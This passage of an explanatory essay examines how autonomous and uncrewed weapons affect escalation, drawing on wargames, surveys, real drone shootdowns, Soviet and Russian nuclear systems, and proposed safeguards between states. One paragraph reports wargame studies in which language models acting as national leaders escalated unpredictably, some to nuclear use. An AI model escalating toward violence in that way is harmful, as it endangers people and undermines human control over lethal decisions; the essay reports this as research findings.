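This result is very clear for such a small experiment. If three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes whichever aircraft they lost, there was only a 1 in 35 chance that all three would be in the crewed group. The teams' discussions also suggest why the responses differed. Teams that lost a drone joked about it, while an officer on a team that lost a crewed aircraft said that "the gloves are off". But most of the drone teams worried about looking weak if they did nothing, and one threatened force if Katunia attacked again.

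Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US military officers, giving them a similar scenario and five possible responses, from doing nothing to a limited airstrike. They again preferred milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the aircraft's pilot had been rescued, so deaths don't fully explain the difference.

The participants were all American, and politicians might respond differently from officers. Nobody played Katunia, so the teams never had to deal with its reaction. Lin-Greenberg also expects a country that keeps losing drones to run out of patience, particularly if it has few of them.

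A more basic limit is that the drone in these games was the target, whereas in the error argument the autonomous weapon attacks and may kill someone. The games suggest that leaders would show restraint if an autonomous weapon shot down an empty drone, but not if it shot down a crewed aircraft.

Removing the crew may also weaken deterrence by making an enemy less afraid of the response to an attack. RAND's wargame suggested that crewed forces may deter better. Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019) reports that some of Lin-Greenberg's participants chose a crewed bomber over a similar uncrewed one because it showed "skin in the game", and that many teams wanted to send both. A country that guards an ally only with drones might therefore tempt a rival to test its commitment.

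### Real drones and real governments

Actual incidents mostly fit the pattern in the wargames:

| Aircraft lost | People on board | Response |
|---|---|---|
| US reconnaissance plane, shot down by North Korea in 1969 | 31, all killed | Large military mobilisation, but no strike |
| Russian drone, shot down by Turkey in October 2015 | None | Russia publicly ignored it |
| Russian jet, shot down by Turkey in November 2015 | 2, one killed | Airstrikes on Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria |
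| US Global Hawk, shot down by Iran in June 2019 | None | Cyberattack |
| US Reaper, lost after a Russian fighter hit it in March 2023 | None | Diplomatic protest and continued flights |

The two Turkish cases come closest to a natural experiment because they involved the same countries and happened only a month apart. But Russia may have found a second incident harder to ignore, and one of the jet's two crew died.

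Iran shot down the Global Hawk on 20 June 2019, when its relations with the United States were already bad because President Trump had withdrawn from the nuclear agreement. The drone cost about $130 million, far more than the crewed aircraft in Lin-Greenberg's games, so a low price can't explain the restraint that followed. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) attributes the restraint to the absence of a crew, and Trump said much the same: "We had nobody in the drone."

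But the United States came close to retaliating. Trump said the day after the incident that he had called off airstrikes about ten minutes before they were due, because he had heard that around 150 people might die and thought this out of proportion to the loss of a drone. American planners had evidently thought airstrikes a reasonable response to losing an uncrewed aircraft, and the strikes were avoided because one person still had time to cancel them.

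On 14 March 2023, two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Black Sea. According to the US military, the fighters dumped fuel on the drone and one hit its propeller, so its operators had to bring it down in the sea. Russia denied any contact. The Pentagon then released video from the Reaper's camera that showed a fighter approaching and, after the picture cut out and returned, a damaged propeller. The American and Russian defence chiefs spoke by telephone the day after the incident, and American drones kept flying in the region.

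That video mattered because it gave both governments evidence to argue over besides each other's claims. With a drone that transmits nothing, the only evidence would have been wreckage at the bottom of the sea.

People flew both American drones by remote control, and people chose to harm them. The incidents are therefore good evidence of how governments respond to losing an uncrewed aircraft, but they provide almost no evidence about weapons that select their own targets. If the Reaper had been programmed to fire at anything flying dangerously close, it might have killed a Russian pilot who meant only to harass it.

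### Threats that leave the decision to a machine

Leaders might deliberately give up control of a weapon to frighten an opponent. In a game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window should win, because the other driver can see that he can no longer swerve. Schwartz and Horowitz asked whether an automated nuclear weapon could make an opponent back down in the same way.

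In the survey's scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030, and President Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. Respondents first read a vague warning and then an explicit nuclear threat. In one version, Putin decides whether to launch. In the other, a computer will launch a nuclear weapon automatically if Russia's sensors detect such an attack.

| Sample | Does automation make nuclear use seem likelier? | Does it make people readier to back down? |
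|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the British public, September 2023 | Yes, by about 12 percentage points | Yes |
| About 1,060 members of the British public, February 2024 | Yes | No clear difference |
| 117 British members of Parliament, October 2024 | No clear difference | Yes, support for crossing the line fell by about 9 points |

The second survey was a harder test because it left out a sentence saying that the computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The MPs thought nuclear use about equally likely in both versions, at just under 40 per cent, but were less willing to risk it when a computer was in charge. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate in that case, or may have thought it easier to justify backing down from a machine.

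These results give reason to worry that a government might automate a threat to make it more frightening. They are weaker evidence that the threat would work. The scenario told respondents that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on, but a real government would struggle to confirm this, and a leader who could secretly keep control of the system would have every reason to do so. Automation also has drawbacks for the country that uses it. In the first survey, respondents thought an accidental launch was over 13 percentage points more likely with an automated system.

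Researchers have also run wargames in which language models make all the decisions. Rivera and colleagues (2024), whose policy brief Stanford HAI published, tested five models and found that all of them escalated in ways that were hard to predict, in some cases to nuclear use. Those models are long out of date, so the experiment is now mostly of historical interest. In Kenneth Payne's 2026 simulations, newer models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers.

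Such simulations test software in the role of a president or an adviser, whereas a drone's target-recognition software can't decide to invade a country. If a model recommends nuclear war, that is a reason not to give it either role, but it doesn't show how often a drone would mistake a fishing boat for a warship or how a government would respond.

### Perimeter, Poseidon and the nuclear link

The Soviet Union built something fairly close to an automated nuclear threat. Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, was meant to guarantee retaliation even if an American attack killed the leadership. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, once someone switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and couldn't communicate with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to officers in a protected bunker.

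Those officers still had to decide, so Perimeter was not an autonomous weapon on this account. Horowitz notes that experts disagree about how it functioned and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Perimeter could even have made war less likely, because leaders who are confident their country can retaliate after their deaths have less reason to launch on a doubtful warning.

In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction instead of an attack. Machine learning might reduce such errors, but developers would have to train it on simulated attacks because there are hardly any real ones. The technology could also make officers less inclined to doubt a warning.

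Poseidon, formerly called Status-6, is a nuclear-powered, nuclear-armed Russian torpedo that Putin announced in 2018. A 2018 RAND paper, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, describes it crossing the ocean at perhaps 100 kilometres per hour and evading anti-submarine defences on its own. It would need this autonomy because radio barely works under water. Putin claimed a successful test in October 2025, but Horowitz still describes Poseidon's existence and readiness as controversial.

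The Poseidon torpedo would presumably attack a city or port that people had chosen before launch, so it would navigate autonomously but not select its own target. It is dangerous because it is slow. At 100 kilometres per hour, it would take 70 hours to travel 7,000 kilometres, while an intercontinental missile arrives in about half an hour. Russia and the United States could agree to stop fighting on the second day and have no way to call off the torpedo. But its slowness also makes it useless for a surprise attack to disarm the enemy, so it gives the United States little reason to strike first.

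Non-nuclear autonomous weapons could also threaten nuclear forces. A country has a second-strike capability if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack for it to retaliate, which usually means hiding them on submarines or mobile launchers. If drones could find and follow these, the country would fear losing them and might launch early. Altmann and Sauer add that swarms could attack the antennas and sensors that nuclear forces depend on. Even if such an attack would probably fail, the possibility would increase distrust.

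Horowitz is more sceptical. To disarm a country, an attacker would have to find all its mobile launchers at the same time, pass on their positions and hit them before they moved. At sea, small underwater drones have limited power and can't easily communicate. On 1 June 2025, Ukrainian drones hidden in lorries struck several Russian air bases and destroyed nuclear-capable strategic bombers, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. It still had its missiles and submarines, though, so its ability to retaliate was never in doubt. This fits Horowitz's main prediction, that governments will take fewer dangerous risks with AI when they trust their second-strike capability.

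The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review commits the United States to keeping a "human in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024, President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons. Horowitz, writing in 2026, lists France, the United Kingdom, China and the United States, but not Russia, as countries that have made commitments of this kind.

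These promises are policy, and a later government can abandon them. The Senate committee's draft defence bill would write the American promise into law. The promises also cover only nuclear weapons. They would not stop a conventional drone from attacking a radar that the other side also uses to detect nuclear missiles, even if the drone's owners did not know about that use.

### Safeguards between states

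Washington and Moscow set up a hotline after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. It is well suited to dealing with mistakes, because a government can use it to explain what happened, ask what the other side saw and say what it will do next. It is much less useful when fighting moves quickly, since an exchange between swarms could be over before anyone used the hotline. It could still stop people from continuing the fight afterwards.

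Distance is more useful before anything goes wrong. If two craft approach each other, the time available to a human supervisor is:

time = distance apart / closing speed

Two jets flying towards each other at 250 metres per second each would meet in 10 seconds if they started 5 kilometres apart, and in 100 seconds if they started 50 kilometres apart. Two uncrewed boats approaching each other at 10 metres per second each would take more than four minutes to meet from 5 kilometres apart. An agreed minimum distance would therefore be easier to accept at sea than in the air, where staying 50 kilometres away might prevent a patrol from observing what it was sent to observe.

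Existing rules for ships and aircraft often don't fit uncrewed ones, according to a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. The report draws on a tabletop game, described by Breaking Defense, that the institute ran with the Hoover Institution. The experts who took part concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules even if China refused or broke its word. This makes sense for rules about avoiding collisions, since one careful captain can often prevent an accident, but less sense for a rule that gives up a military advantage.

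Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the American and Soviet navies. Under it, governments would share information about where and how they deploy systems that use machine learning. This would help an officer recognise a malfunction. But governments will be reluctant to reveal much, because the same information would help an enemy fool the software. Sixty countries have also endorsed a non-binding political declaration on responsible military use of AI.

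Altmann and Sauer consider an agreement between the leading powers to keep swarms apart and to bar attacks on nuclear weapons. They think it unlikely because each side would lose so much military capability. A narrower promise not to send autonomous weapons near nuclear bases seems more realistic, since neither Russia nor the United States has much to gain from making the other fear for its nuclear forces. Both countries would have to disclose the locations of enough of those forces to make the promise meaningful.

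Altmann and Sauer would also require "glass boxes" that securely record a weapon's sensor data and the operator's commands. The records are mainly meant for checking compliance with a treaty, which the UN talks are still far from producing, but they could also support an apology. The victim's experts would have to believe that nobody had altered the data, and if a drone explodes without transmitting anything, its record would have to be stored somewhere else.

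Each country can also build a circuit breaker into its own weapons. If A's drones need a person's approval to fire more than five shots, their fire can't keep growing automatically, whatever B's software does. But if B learned the limit, it could send six attackers.
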